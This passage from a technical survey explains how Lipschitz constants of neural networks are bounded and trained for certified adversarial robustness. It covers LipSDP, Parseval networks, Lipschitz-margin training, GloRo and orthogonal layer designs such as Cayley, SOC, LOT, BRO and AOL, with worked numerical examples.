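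Most networks instead use zero padding, which treats everything beyond the border as zero. The frequencies then mix at the edges, and the spectral norm computed for circular padding may be too small. For example, suppose a kernel subtracts from each number in the signal (a, b, c) its right-hand neighbour. With circular padding, the output is (a − b, b − c, c − a) and the spectral norm is √3 ≈ 1.732. With zero padding, the output is (a − b, b − c, c). This maps (1, −2, 2), which has length 3, to (3, −4, 2), which has length √29 ≈ 5.385, so the spectral norm is at least 1.795.

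The same thing can happen in a real network. For one layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the circular calculation by Delattre and colleagues gave 4.39, while power iteration with zero padding gave 4.41. For most other layers the two methods agreed to within 1%.

*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives two ways to compute a guaranteed upper bound on the spectral norm of a convolutional layer with zero padding. The first multiplies the Gram iteration bound for circular padding by a correction factor, which approaches 1 as the image gets larger. With a 3×3 kernel and the third Gram iterate, the factor is about 1.037 for a 32×32 image and 1.005 for a 224×224 image. The second applies Gram iteration directly to the kernel by repeatedly convolving it with itself, which avoids building the layer's full matrix.

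Accuracy on each layer matters because the errors multiply across layers. In the ResNet-18 experiment, an earlier approximation for convolutions overstated layer norms by at most 82%, but its bound for the whole network was 88 times the bound from power iteration with zero padding. The circular Gram method's bound was 1.47 times the power iteration bound.

### Tighter bounds for the whole network

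Multiplying the layers' spectral norms introduces error even when each norm is exact. One could instead try to compute the Lipschitz constant of the whole network directly. In a two-layer ReLU network with weight matrices M₁ and M₂, each hidden neuron is either active or inactive at a given input. The network's local slope is then the spectral norm of M₂ · diag(s) · M₁, where s has a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. The Lipschitz constant is the largest of these norms over all the patterns s that occur. With 100 hidden neurons, there could be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns.

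Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every such network unless P = NP. They showed that a solver for this problem could also maximise any convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which is already known to be NP-hard.

Semidefinite programming is a compromise. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, which uses the fact that a ReLU's slope is always between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by a and its output by z, then z has the same sign as a (or is zero) and is no larger in size, so z(a − z) ≥ 0. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight, adds the results, and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable Lipschitz bound. This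 search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem with a constraint on the eigenvalues of a matrix.

The method gives the exact answer for diag(2, 0.5), a ReLU, and diag(0.5, 2). Suppose the first input coordinate changes by x. The neuron's input then changes by 2x, its output by some z, and the network's output by z/2. Adding half of the neuron's inequality gives

(z/2)² ≤ (z/2)² + ½z(2x − z) = x² − (x − z/2)² ≤ x².

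For the second coordinate the neuron's input changes by x/2 and the network's output by 2z. A weight of 8 gives

(2z)² ≤ (2z)² + 8z(x/2 − z) = x² − (x − 2z)² ≤ x².

Neither coordinate can grow, so the constant is at most 1, where the product rule gave 4.

The 2019 paper also proposes a larger version with inequalities between pairs of neurons, but these are not valid for ReLUs. They require that if the difference between two neurons' inputs stays the same, so does the difference between their outputs. If one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and the other's from −1 to 0, the difference between the inputs stays at 1, but the difference between the outputs rises from 0 to 1. The paper reports that the larger version nearly matches the true constant, but this result does not carry over to the valid versions, which use one weight per neuron or per layer.

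The main obstacle is the size of the matrix in the constraint, which has a row for every input value and every hidden neuron. For a CIFAR image and a single convolutional layer with 64 channels at full resolution, that is 68,608 rows and about 4.7 billion entries. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which helps most with deep networks and does not loosen the bound. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of norms. LipLT scales better than LipSDP but gives less accurate bounds.

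LipSDP can also be loose because, like the product, it ignores the biases. Kuang and colleagues construct ReLU networks for which any bound that ignores the biases overestimates the Lipschitz constant by a factor proportional to the layer's width.

### Bounds near a single input

A local bound can be smaller than a global one because some neurons cannot switch on within the chosen distance of the input. Suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons with weight rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). Its global constant is 4. At some input, the first neuron's value before the ReLU is −3. Within a distance of 0.5, that value can rise by at most 2, so the neuron's output stays at zero. Deleting its row leaves a local bound of 1. In a deeper network, one can also delete the matching column of the next weight matrix, which often makes the product of the norms smaller. Huang and colleagues built such local bounds into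 training in 2021.

One has to repeat the calculation for every input and, to get the tightest result, for every radius. Deciding which neurons can change also becomes harder with depth, because one has to bound the values that reach each layer, and loose bounds leave fewer neurons to delete. Kuang and colleagues list newer local methods, including one from 2025 by Xu and Sivaranjani, and note that computing tight ranges for the neurons is intractable in general. In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues questioned whether local Lipschitz bounds have any advantage over other local verification methods, which can be more accurate with a similar amount of computation.

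### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

Scaman and Virmaux computed a product bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet. With this bound, the single-constant certificate would require a margin of about 51 million to certify an image at ε = 1. Their greedy version of SeqLip lowers the estimate to 5.45 × 10⁶, which would still require a margin of almost 8 million.

Better calculations can recover only part of this. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the same authors obtained a product bound of 4.5 million, and the steepest slope they found was 107.8. The true constant lies between the two. Even if it were exactly 107.8, certifying an image at the usual MNIST radius of 1.58 with a single constant would require a margin of about 241. An ordinary network is also not robust on some images, as with the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues measured, and no valid method can certify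 those images.

The network therefore has to change. Kuang and colleagues accept that the product bound is far too loose for arbitrary networks, but find that it becomes nearly exact when training penalises the bound.

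## Penalising the Lipschitz bound during training

Regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises an unwanted property of the network. The weights can still take any value, so the penalty doesn't fix the Lipschitz constant in advance. Certifying the network's predictions therefore requires computing a valid bound after training.

Some penalties depend only on the weights. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, and spectral norm regularisation penalises each layer's largest singular value. Both encourage a small Lipschitz constant but don't account for the margin, although the certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. Training can therefore lower such a penalty by shrinking the network's logits, without increasing any certified radius. Other methods compute a Lipschitz bound at every training step, compare it with the margin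 of each training image, and use the same formula for certification after training.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, wanted every hidden layer to have a spectral norm of about 1. Up to a constant factor, their penalty on a weight matrix W is

‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. In terms of the singular values σᵢ of W, the penalty is the sum of (σᵢ² − 1)². It is zero only if W preserves the length of every vector. (A matrix with fewer rows than columns cannot do this, so the aim is then WWᵀ = I. Both versions of the penalty have the same gradient.)

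The gradient of the penalty is 4W(WᵀW − I), so a gradient step of size 1/8 replaces W with

W − ½W(WᵀW − I) = (3/2)W − ½WWᵀW.

This is one step of Björck orthogonalisation, an iterative method for turning a matrix into a nearby orthogonal one. The step keeps the singular vectors and changes each singular value from σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. Convergence is very fast near 1, because each step reduces a small shortfall e from 1 to about 1.5e².

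A few steps still give no strict guarantee. The value that started at 0.5 never reaches exactly 1, so the layer is only approximately orthogonal. A singular value that starts too high can diverge. For example, one that starts at 2.3 grows in magnitude to 2.63, then 5.18. If no singular value exceeds 2, one full step brings the spectral norm to at most 1 in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors can push it above 1.

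Cisse and colleagues took much smaller steps. Their update is (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, which is the Björck step when β = ½, but they used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR and 0.0001 on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. With β = 0.0003, one update moves a singular value of 1.1 only to 1.09993. They made one update after each ordinary training step, and in fully connected layers they applied it to a random 30% of the rows. The singular values ended up tightly concentrated around 1, but this does not put an upper bound on them.

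Small deviations compound over many layers. If ‖WᵀW − I‖ is 0.1, the spectral norm may be as high as √1.1 ≈ 1.049, and 50 such layers could stretch a perturbation by a factor of 10.8. A nonzero penalty allows a spectral norm above 1, although Luo and colleagues write that the penalty ensures a norm of at most 1. The last layer of a Parseval network has only weight decay, which does not bound its norm.

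The design also makes each residual block output a weighted average of x and g(x) instead of their sum, so if g is 1-Lipschitz, the block's bound is 1 rather than 2. Training adjusts the averaging weights and, after each step, moves them back to non-negative values that sum to 1.

Cisse and colleagues tested their networks with attacks but did not certify their robustness. On CIFAR-100, they compared 28-layer wide residual networks under the one-step gradient-sign attack. When the perturbation's Euclidean norm was 1% of the image's, the Parseval network had an accuracy of 55.41% and the ordinary one 44.62%. The Parseval network was also slightly more accurate on clean images, at 80.72% compared with 79.70%.

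A year later, Tsuzuku and colleagues got different results with a stronger attack. They trained 16-layer wide residual networks on SVHN and attacked them with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for a small perturbation over many steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent without an attack and at three L2 perturbation sizes. The last column shows their own method, Lipschitz-margin training.

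| Perturbation size | Weight decay | Parseval | Spectral norm penalty | Lipschitz-margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31 | 98.30 | 98.27 | 96.38 |
| 0.2 | 72.38 | 71.35 | 73.66 | 86.90 |
| 0.5 | 20.98 | 17.92 | 20.35 | 55.11 |
| 1.0 | 2.02 | 0.94 | 1.39 | 17.69 |

The Parseval network did no better than one trained with plain weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute this to the batch normalisation layers, which can rescale the signal and so cancel the penalty's effect on the weights. The weight penalties also did not enlarge the margins.

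### Lipschitz-margin training

Lipschitz-margin training builds the certificate into the loss. The designer chooses a target radius c. At each training step, the program computes the logits and a Lipschitz bound L for the whole network, including batch normalisation. It then adds √2 · c · L to every logit except that of the true class and computes the usual cross-entropy loss on these adjusted logits. The true class keeps the highest adjusted logit only if its margin is larger than √2 · c · L, and therefore its certified radius is larger than c.

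The earlier image has logits of 3.1 for the true class and 2.6 for its only rival, with L = 1. For c = 36/255, the program adds 0.200 to the rival's logit, giving 2.800, which is still below 3.1. For c = 108/255, it adds 0.599, giving 3.199, which is above 3.1. The loss then treats the image as misclassified, even though the network labels it correctly.

The loss can fall because the margin grows or because L shrinks. Its slope with respect to L is √2 · c times the total probability that softmax assigns to the rivals after the adjustment. In the example, the slope is 0.085 for c = 36/255 and 0.314 for c = 108/255. When an image has a large margin, softmax assigns its rivals almost no probability, so the image contributes almost nothing to the gradient with respect to L. Weight decay, in contrast, keeps pushing the weights toward zero however large the certified radii already are.

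A network cannot avoid the penalty in this loss by scaling up its logits. Multiplying them all by ten also multiplies L by ten, so the rival that led by 0.099 at c = 108/255 now leads by 0.99 and the loss rises. However, Tsuzuku and colleagues note that if c is extremely large, the best network is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier.

The weights change little between training steps, so the program starts power iteration from the previous step's vector and runs only one more round to update L. This takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch, whereas starting afresh at every step would be slow. The resulting estimate may be slightly too low, which does no harm during training.

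Certification needs an upper bound, so Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to the result of power iteration. For a single random start, their theorem guarantees that the corrected value is an upper bound with a probability of only about 20%. With 128 independent starts, the probability that the largest corrected value is not an upper bound is below 10⁻¹².

The SVHN network was much harder to certify than the small MNIST network. Its median certified radius was just above 0.029, about a fifth of 36/255. After Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced some of its convolutions and trained with c = 0.1, the median exceeded 0.08, but clean accuracy dropped to 86%. In 2018, they knew of no larger network with any certification.

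### GloRo: a class for "not certified"

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made the certification test part of the network's output. Their GloRo Net has the usual logits and one extra logit, written y_⊥, for inputs that it cannot certify. Suppose class j has the highest ordinary logit, and the lead of j over class i has a Lipschitz bound L_ij. Then

y_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (y_i + ε · L_ij).

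A perturbation of length ε can reduce the lead of class j over class i by at most ε · L_ij. The formula adds this amount to the score of each class i other than j, and y_⊥ is the highest result. If y_j is larger than y_⊥, no perturbation of length ε or less can raise another class's score above j's. If y_⊥ is the largest, the network outputs "not certified".

In the truck, car and ship example, the logits are 3.1, 2.6 and 2.0, and L_ij is 0.632 for truck and car and 1.732 for truck and ship. At ε = 108/255, the car logit plus εL_ij is 2.868, and the same sum for the ship is 2.734. The extra logit is the larger of the two, 2.868, which is below 3.1, so the prediction is still truck. At ε = 0.7, the sums are 3.043 and 3.212, so the extra class has the highest logit. The prediction switches at ε = 0.635, the certified radius from the pairwise formula. Leino and colleagues also give a simpler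 version that bounds each logit separately and adds the two constants. In this example the constants add up to 2 for every pair of classes, so the extra class would have the highest logit at any ε above 0.25.

Training needs no special loss. The program marks the extra class as wrong for every training image and minimises the ordinary cross-entropy. At ε = 0.7 in the example, softmax gives the extra class a probability of 0.37, and the network can lower the loss by reducing that probability. Let p be the probability of the extra class and i the rival that determines y_⊥. Then:

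1. Raising y_⊥ by a small amount raises the loss by p times that amount.
2. Since y_⊥ = y_i + ε · L_ij, the slope of the loss with respect to L_ij is ε · p.
3. L_ij is the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms and the length of w_j − w_i. Its slope with respect to one of those norms is the product of all the other factors.
4. A layer's spectral norm changes fastest when its weights change in the direction u₁v₁ᵀ, where v₁ is the input direction that the layer stretches most and u₁ is the matching output direction.

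A gradient step through L_ij therefore reduces each layer's stretching only in the direction it stretches most. Lipschitz-margin training uses the same chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to the weights. To improve certified accuracy further, Leino and colleagues also used a loss with separate terms for correct and robust predictions.

GloRo Nets are named for global robustness, the property that no two inputs within ε of each other receive different ordinary classes. A GloRo Net built for radius ε/2 has this property. If it certifies two inputs at most ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε/2 of both and must have the same label as each. The network abstains in a strip around every decision boundary.

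Hein and Andriushchenko argued in 2017 that global bounds are too loose. Leino and colleagues responded by proving that if local Lipschitz constants certify a classifier's predictions on some finite set of inputs, another classifier can make the same predictions there and certify all of them with a single global constant. The proof assigns every point in space to the nearest input in the set and scores the point by its distance to the closest border between regions with different labels. Differently labelled inputs are more than 2ε apart, so each input is more than ε from such a border. The construction needs every label in advance, so it doesn't cover new images, and Leino and colleagues concede that training may not find such a network.

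"Globally-Robust Neural Networks" compares convolutional GloRo networks with earlier deterministic methods on three datasets. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, GloRo reached a certified accuracy of 62.8%, against 47.9% for BCP, a 2020 method based on local Lipschitz bounds. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255 the figures were 58.4% and 51.3%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, they were 22.4% and 20.1%. GloRo also trained faster, taking 6.9 seconds per pass over the CIFAR-10 training set against BCP's 47.5, and it certified the whole test set in 0.4 seconds. Later networks have passed these 2021 accuracies, partly by replacing the ReLU with MinMax, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs.

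Their measurements of the Lipschitz constant show how much training tightened the bound. For the CIFAR-10 network, the computed global bound was 15.8 and the steepest slope they found anywhere was 11.0, so the bound was at most 1.44 times the true constant. An ordinarily trained network of the same design had a bound above ten million. Near individual images, however, the steepest slope they found averaged only 3.7. If that search came close to the true local constants, the network's global constant was still about three times its average local constant.

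GloRo's certificate also needs an accurate Lipschitz constant after training. Leino and colleagues run power iteration until it converges, which approaches each spectral norm from below. Other researchers have since found faults in GloRo's certification software.

### LiResNet and the move to ImageNet

GloRo worked well with shallow convolutional networks, but ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, needed deeper ones. Deep plain networks are hard to train when their spectral norms are small. A large square matrix of random Gaussian weights, scaled so that its spectral norm is 1, roughly halves the length of a typical vector, because most of its singular values are well below the largest. After twelve such layers, about 1/4,000 of the signal remains, and the gradients shrink just as much during backpropagation.

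Ordinary residual blocks avoid this by carrying x forward unchanged, but their simple bound of 1 + Lip(g) ignores any cancellation between x and g(x). Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, solved the problem with a linear residual block. Their network, LiResNet, moves the nonlinearity outside the block, which computes

x + Wx = (I + W)x,

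where W is a convolution. The whole block is then a single linear map, and its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of I + W. Since I + W is itself a convolution, whose kernel has an extra 1 at the centre for each channel's connection to itself, power iteration can be applied to it directly. For the earlier block x − 0.5x, this gives the exact constant. The product over several blocks can still be loose, but no looseness comes from adding x and Wx.

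A block of this kind can represent only what an ordinary convolution can, since both are linear, but it gives training a better starting point. If W initially has a spectral norm of at most 0.1, all singular values of I + W lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Twelve such blocks, each divided by its largest possible norm of 1.1, preserve at least 9% of a vector's length, as long as the activations between them preserve length too.

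Hu, Zou and colleagues trained LiResNet with a GloRo-style bound and a new loss, EMMA, which aims to increase the margin over all rival classes at once. LiResNet was the first network to provide fast deterministic certificates on ImageNet, with a clean accuracy of about 46% and a certified accuracy of about 35% at ε = 36/255. That radius is about a seventh of the ε = 1 often used in work on randomised smoothing.

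### Maximising the certified radius directly

Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo both aim for a fixed certified radius. In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues proposed certified radius maximisation, which instead rewards a larger radius for every correctly classified image. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty that decreases as the radius grows.

For each rival i, let r_i be the lead of the true class over i divided by the Lipschitz bound for that lead. The certified radius is the smallest r_i. Used directly, this minimum would send the gradient to one rival at a time, so Fazlyab and colleagues use a smooth version,

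R_soft = −(1/t) · log Σ exp(−t · r_i),

where t controls how closely it follows the minimum. R_soft is never larger than the certified radius, and with K classes it is smaller by at most log(K − 1)/t. In the truck example, r is 0.791 for the car and 0.635 for the ship. With t = 10, R_soft is 0.616. The ship receives 83% of the gradient and the car 17%, so training works hardest on the pair of classes that limits the radius, but the other pair also counts.

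The method uses LipLT, the bound that splits each ReLU into ½z and a remainder with Lipschitz constant ½. For two weight matrices with a ReLU between them, it gives

½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖.

With W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2), the product W₂W₁ is the identity, so the bound is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, whereas the product of the two norms is 4. In a deeper network, LipLT multiplies the matrices along every stretch between two remainders before taking norms, so its bound can account for such cancellation across many layers. The number of norms grows with the square of the depth, but a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel. Fazlyab and colleagues also bound each difference of two logits directly, by treating it as the output of the network.

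On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the LipLT bound, the average bound for a pair of classes was 11.26 with LipLT and 93.52 with the simple product. On MNIST, the product bound certified barely 1% of the test images at ε = 1.58, while LipLT certified 63.37% on the same trained network. Training had made the LipLT bound small but left the product bound large. GloRo's networks, which are trained on the product bound, do well with it. A network therefore needs to be trained with the bound that will later certify it.

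In their 2023 comparison with other methods, Fazlyab and colleagues list GloRo's certified accuracy on MNIST as 50.1%, but Leino and colleagues reported 62.8%, which reduces the new method's lead to about half a point. On CIFAR-10, the new method reached 64.16% at 36/255, compared with 58.4% for GloRo and 63.8% for a much larger 1-Lipschitz network. On Tiny-ImageNet it reached 17.98%, more than four points below GloRo. The amount of computation may limit its use on problems with many classes, since Tiny-ImageNet has 19,900 pairs of classes and ImageNet has 499,500. Fazlyab and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the number of settings to tune by hand.

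### Making the simple product nearly exact

In a 2026 preprint, Kuang and colleagues instead keep the simplest bound, the product of the layers' spectral norms, and train the network until that bound is accurate. Their loss is the usual data loss plus λ times this product, with λ = 0.01 in the main experiments. It has no target radius and does not treat the margin separately.

The pair diag(a, 1/a) and diag(1/a, a) shows why such a penalty can remove looseness in the bound as well as steepness in the network. Without a nonlinearity between them, the two matrices multiply to the identity for every a, so changing a does not affect the network's function or the data loss. For a ≥ 1 the product bound is a². If a starts at 2, the penalty pushes it down to 1, and the bound falls from 4 to the true constant of 1 without reducing accuracy. Kuang and colleagues prove a general version for linear networks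 of any depth that have to compute the identity. The product bound is exact only when every matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and these weights also minimise the bound.

The penalty depends only on each layer's largest singular value, so the smaller ones can grow towards it without increasing the penalty. Weight decay, by contrast, shrinks all of them. In the trained MNIST networks, each layer's singular values clustered near the largest one, as the linear theory suggests.

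Nonlinear networks have other sources of slack, which Kuang and colleagues address by changing the activation. A ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs, but the bound uses a slope of 1. They replace each neuron's single output with several outputs whose squared slopes always add up to 1, such as the pair (cos z, sin z), with slopes −sin z and cos z. This pair also removes the need for biases inside the activation, because cos(z + b) = cos b · cos z − sin b · sin z, and the next weight matrix can absorb the constants cos b and sin b. Biases therefore can't create cancellations that the product bound does not account for. The absolute value |z|, whose slope is always 1 or −1, also has no flat region.

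In the MNIST experiment, the same network was trained with and without the penalty. The steepest slope between two inputs was then estimated as the largest found in twenty searches, each starting from a pair of training images. Any slope found this way is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| | Product bound | Steepest slope found | Ratio | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 | 1.70% |
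| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 | 1.41% |

The penalty made the network at least ten times less steep and brought the bound to within about 10% of the true constant, without increasing the test error. Under a 40-step attack at ε = 0.5, the error rate fell from 13.04% to 4.90%. In further tests with other activations, most of the improvement came from the penalty. The absolute value often gave the tightest bounds and the ReLU the loosest.

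Kuang and colleagues report a constant of 5.69, far below the 50 to 500 of earlier networks with similar accuracy. But the certified radius also depends on the margins. With L = 5.69, the single-constant certificate needs a margin of about 4.0 at ε = 0.5 and 12.7 at the usual MNIST radius of 1.58. They test attacks only up to ε = 0.5, and their experiments cover only MNIST and Iris, a set of 150 flowers with four measurements each. It is not yet known whether penalising the plain product keeps that bound as tight in the deep convolutional networks used for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

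## Linear and convolutional layers that are 1-Lipschitz by design

When training uses a penalty to control a network's Lipschitz constant, a bound on the constant must be computed afterwards. A designer can instead fix the bound in advance. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained parameter matrix θ, and a fixed map Φ turns θ into the weight matrix W = Φ(θ), whose spectral norm is at most 1 for every θ. The layer then computes Wx + b. Gradients are backpropagated through Φ to θ, so ordinary optimisers and losses still work.

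If the activations are also 1-Lipschitz, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is at most 1 throughout training, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. But each training step has to compute Φ and its gradient, and the network can only use weight matrices that Φ can produce.

### Why dividing by the spectral norm is not enough

The simplest choice is spectral normalisation, Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for image-generating networks. Software estimates the norm by power iteration and divides the kernel by it, so the kernel keeps its dimensions. If the iteration has not converged, the spectral norm of W can be slightly above 1.

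A larger problem is that spectral normalisation divides all the singular values by the largest one. The matrices diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2) from the discussion of product bounds become diag(1, 0.25) and diag(0.25, 1). Applying one after the other multiplies every vector by 0.25, so ten such pairs leave less than a millionth of the signal. The product bound is 1, which is four times the true Lipschitz constant, the same ratio as before normalisation.

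Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, describe the same effect in real networks. Activations shrink during the forward pass, and gradients shrink during the backward pass.

An orthogonal layer doesn't shrink any direction, because all its singular values equal 1. A product of square orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product bound of 1 is exact for a stack of these linear layers of any depth. Backpropagation multiplies by the transposed matrices, which are orthogonal too, so gradients also keep their length. With activations between the layers, the bound stays tight only if the activations also preserve lengths. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs must map some input directions to zero, but it can preserve length in every direction orthogonal to those.

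Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, compared spectral normalisation with their orthogonal layers in the same CIFAR-10 architecture. Certified accuracy at ε = 36/255 was 55.71% with spectral normalisation and 59.16% with orthogonal layers. Orthogonality may not explain the whole gap, since a method that takes less computation and only bounds each convolution's norm by 1 reached 57.50%. Trockman and Kolter suspected that the benefit came mainly from precise control of the Lipschitz constant, and that exact orthogonality might matter more in deeper networks.

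### Cayley and the matrix exponential

Two of the maps start by computing A = θ − θᵀ. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. The Cayley transform is

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

The matrix I + A is always invertible. If (I + A)v were zero for some vector v, then v · v would equal −v · Av. But v · Av is zero for every skew-symmetric A, so v must be zero. The transpose of W is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Since I + A and I − A commute, the factors in WᵀW cancel and leave I, so W is orthogonal.

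For example, let θ have rows (1, 2) and (1.5, 3). Then:

1. A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The diagonal entries of θ cancel and have no effect.
2. I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
3. I + A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1). Its determinant is 1.25, so its inverse is I − A divided by 1.25.
4. W is therefore (I − A)² / 1.25, which has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix is a rotation by about 53 degrees. Larger entries in A would increase the angle, but never to exactly 180 degrees, because the Cayley transform cannot produce a matrix with an eigenvalue of −1. This also rules out reflections. Multiplying W by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s makes the missing matrices reachable, but gradient descent cannot choose the signs. Trockman and Kolter tried random signs and found no improvement.

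Singla and Feizi's skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), from 2021, uses the matrix exponential instead:

W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

Since Aᵀ = −A, the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), its inverse, so W is orthogonal. With the same A as above, W rotates vectors by 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) in the opposite direction. The exponential also cannot produce reflections, because its determinant is always 1.

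Software must truncate the series, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. If it stops after A²/2 in this example, W stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + 0.5⁴/4), or about 1.008. Adding terms shrinks the error quickly. The error also grows quickly with the size of A, so SOC rescales A to keep the error small.

### Setting every singular value to 1

Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, use a map that has no trouble with reflections. Layer-wise orthogonal training, or LOT, computes

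W = (θθᵀ)^(−1/2) θ.

If θ has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, then θθᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ and its inverse square root is UΣ⁻¹Uᵀ. Multiplying this by θ gives UVᵀ, so LOT keeps the singular vectors of θ and sets every singular value to 1. This matrix, the polar factor of θ, is the orthogonal matrix closest to θ. An orthogonal θ maps to itself, so LOT can produce every orthogonal matrix. Multiplying θ by a positive constant doesn't change LOT's output. In SOC, however, shrinking θ pushes W towards the identity. Xu and colleagues argue that this biases SOC, because weight decay and SOC's own rescaling both keep θ small.

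LOT computes the inverse square root with Newton's method, which needs only matrix multiplications but takes several rounds at every training step. Each round changes the singular values exactly as a Björck step does. Xu and colleagues say LOT's main limitation is the amount of computation training requires. They also found that running many rounds in 32-bit arithmetic was sometimes unstable, and that deep networks were hard to train unless most layers started as the identity.

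Cholesky orthogonalisation, which Hu, Leino and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids the square root. Any positive definite matrix can be written as LLᵀ, where L is lower triangular. If θθᵀ = LLᵀ, then

W = L⁻¹θ

satisfies WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)L⁻ᵀ = I. This amounts to taking the rows of θ one at a time, removing the part that overlaps with earlier rows, and scaling the rest to length 1. The amount of computation still grows with the cube of the matrix size, but no iteration is needed and standard software solves triangular systems very efficiently. Implementations add a small multiple of the identity to θθᵀ so that the factorisation always exists. This pushes the singular values of W slightly below 1, which is harmless for the certificate.

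### Block reflectors

Lai and colleagues' block reflector orthogonal layer (BRO), from 2025, is built from reflections. Here θ has fewer columns than rows, and

W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

The matrix P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects a vector onto the space spanned by the columns of θ. The matrix W = I − 2P flips the sign of the vector's component in that space and leaves the rest unchanged, so it preserves the vector's length. Since W is symmetric and P² = P, we have WᵀW = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P² = I.

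If θ is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). This is a reflection, which Cayley and SOC cannot produce. A single block reflector cannot produce the 53-degree rotation from the Cayley example, because its eigenvalues are all 1 or −1 and applying it twice gives back the input. A deep network can combine reflections, though, and two in a row can make a rotation. The formula is exact without iteration, and the matrix to invert has only as many rows as θ has columns. The designer has to choose the number of columns in advance. A square, invertible θ would be useless because it always gives W = −I.

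### AOL: rescaling the columns

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers (AOL) need no inverse and no iteration. They multiply each column of θ by its own factor:

W = θD, where D is diagonal and D_ii = (Σ_j |θᵀθ|_ij)^(−1/2).

Entry (i, j) of θᵀθ is the dot product of columns i and j of θ. A column's factor therefore depends on its length and on its dot products with the other columns.

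To prove that W never lengthens a vector v, let M = θᵀθ and w = Dv. Then ‖Wv‖² = wᵀMw.

1. Replacing every term by its absolute value gives wᵀMw ≤ Σ |M_ij| |w_i| |w_j|, summed over all i and j.
2. Since |w_i||w_j| ≤ ½(w_i² + w_j²) and M is symmetric, this is at most Σ_i (Σ_j |M_ij|) w_i².
3. The inner sum is 1/D_ii² and w_i = D_ii v_i, so the total is Σ v_i² = ‖v‖².

Suppose θ has columns (2, 2) and (1, −0.5). Their squared lengths are 8 and 1.25, and their dot product is 1. The row sums of |θᵀθ| are 9 and 2.25, so AOL multiplies the columns by 1/3 and 2/3. The resulting matrix W has columns (2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3), and its singular values are 1 and 2/3. Spectral normalisation of θ would give singular values of 1 and 0.37. AOL keeps more of the weaker direction because it shrinks the long column more than the short one.

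When the columns of θ are perpendicular, the row sums are the squared column lengths, and W is exactly orthogonal. Overlapping columns shrink the layer's output range, so training may reduce the overlap, although the method doesn't require it. Prach and Lampert checked a trained 3×3 convolution by multiplying its full matrix by the transpose. With a few exceptions, the diagonal entries of the product were close to 1 and the others were very close to 0.

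### Convolutions in the frequency domain

With circular padding, the Fourier transform splits a convolutional layer into small matrices, one per frequency. If each of these matrices is unitary (the complex equivalent of orthogonal), the convolution is orthogonal. Making the kernel matrix orthogonal is not enough, because neighbouring positions of the kernel overlap, so the same pixel contributes to several outputs.

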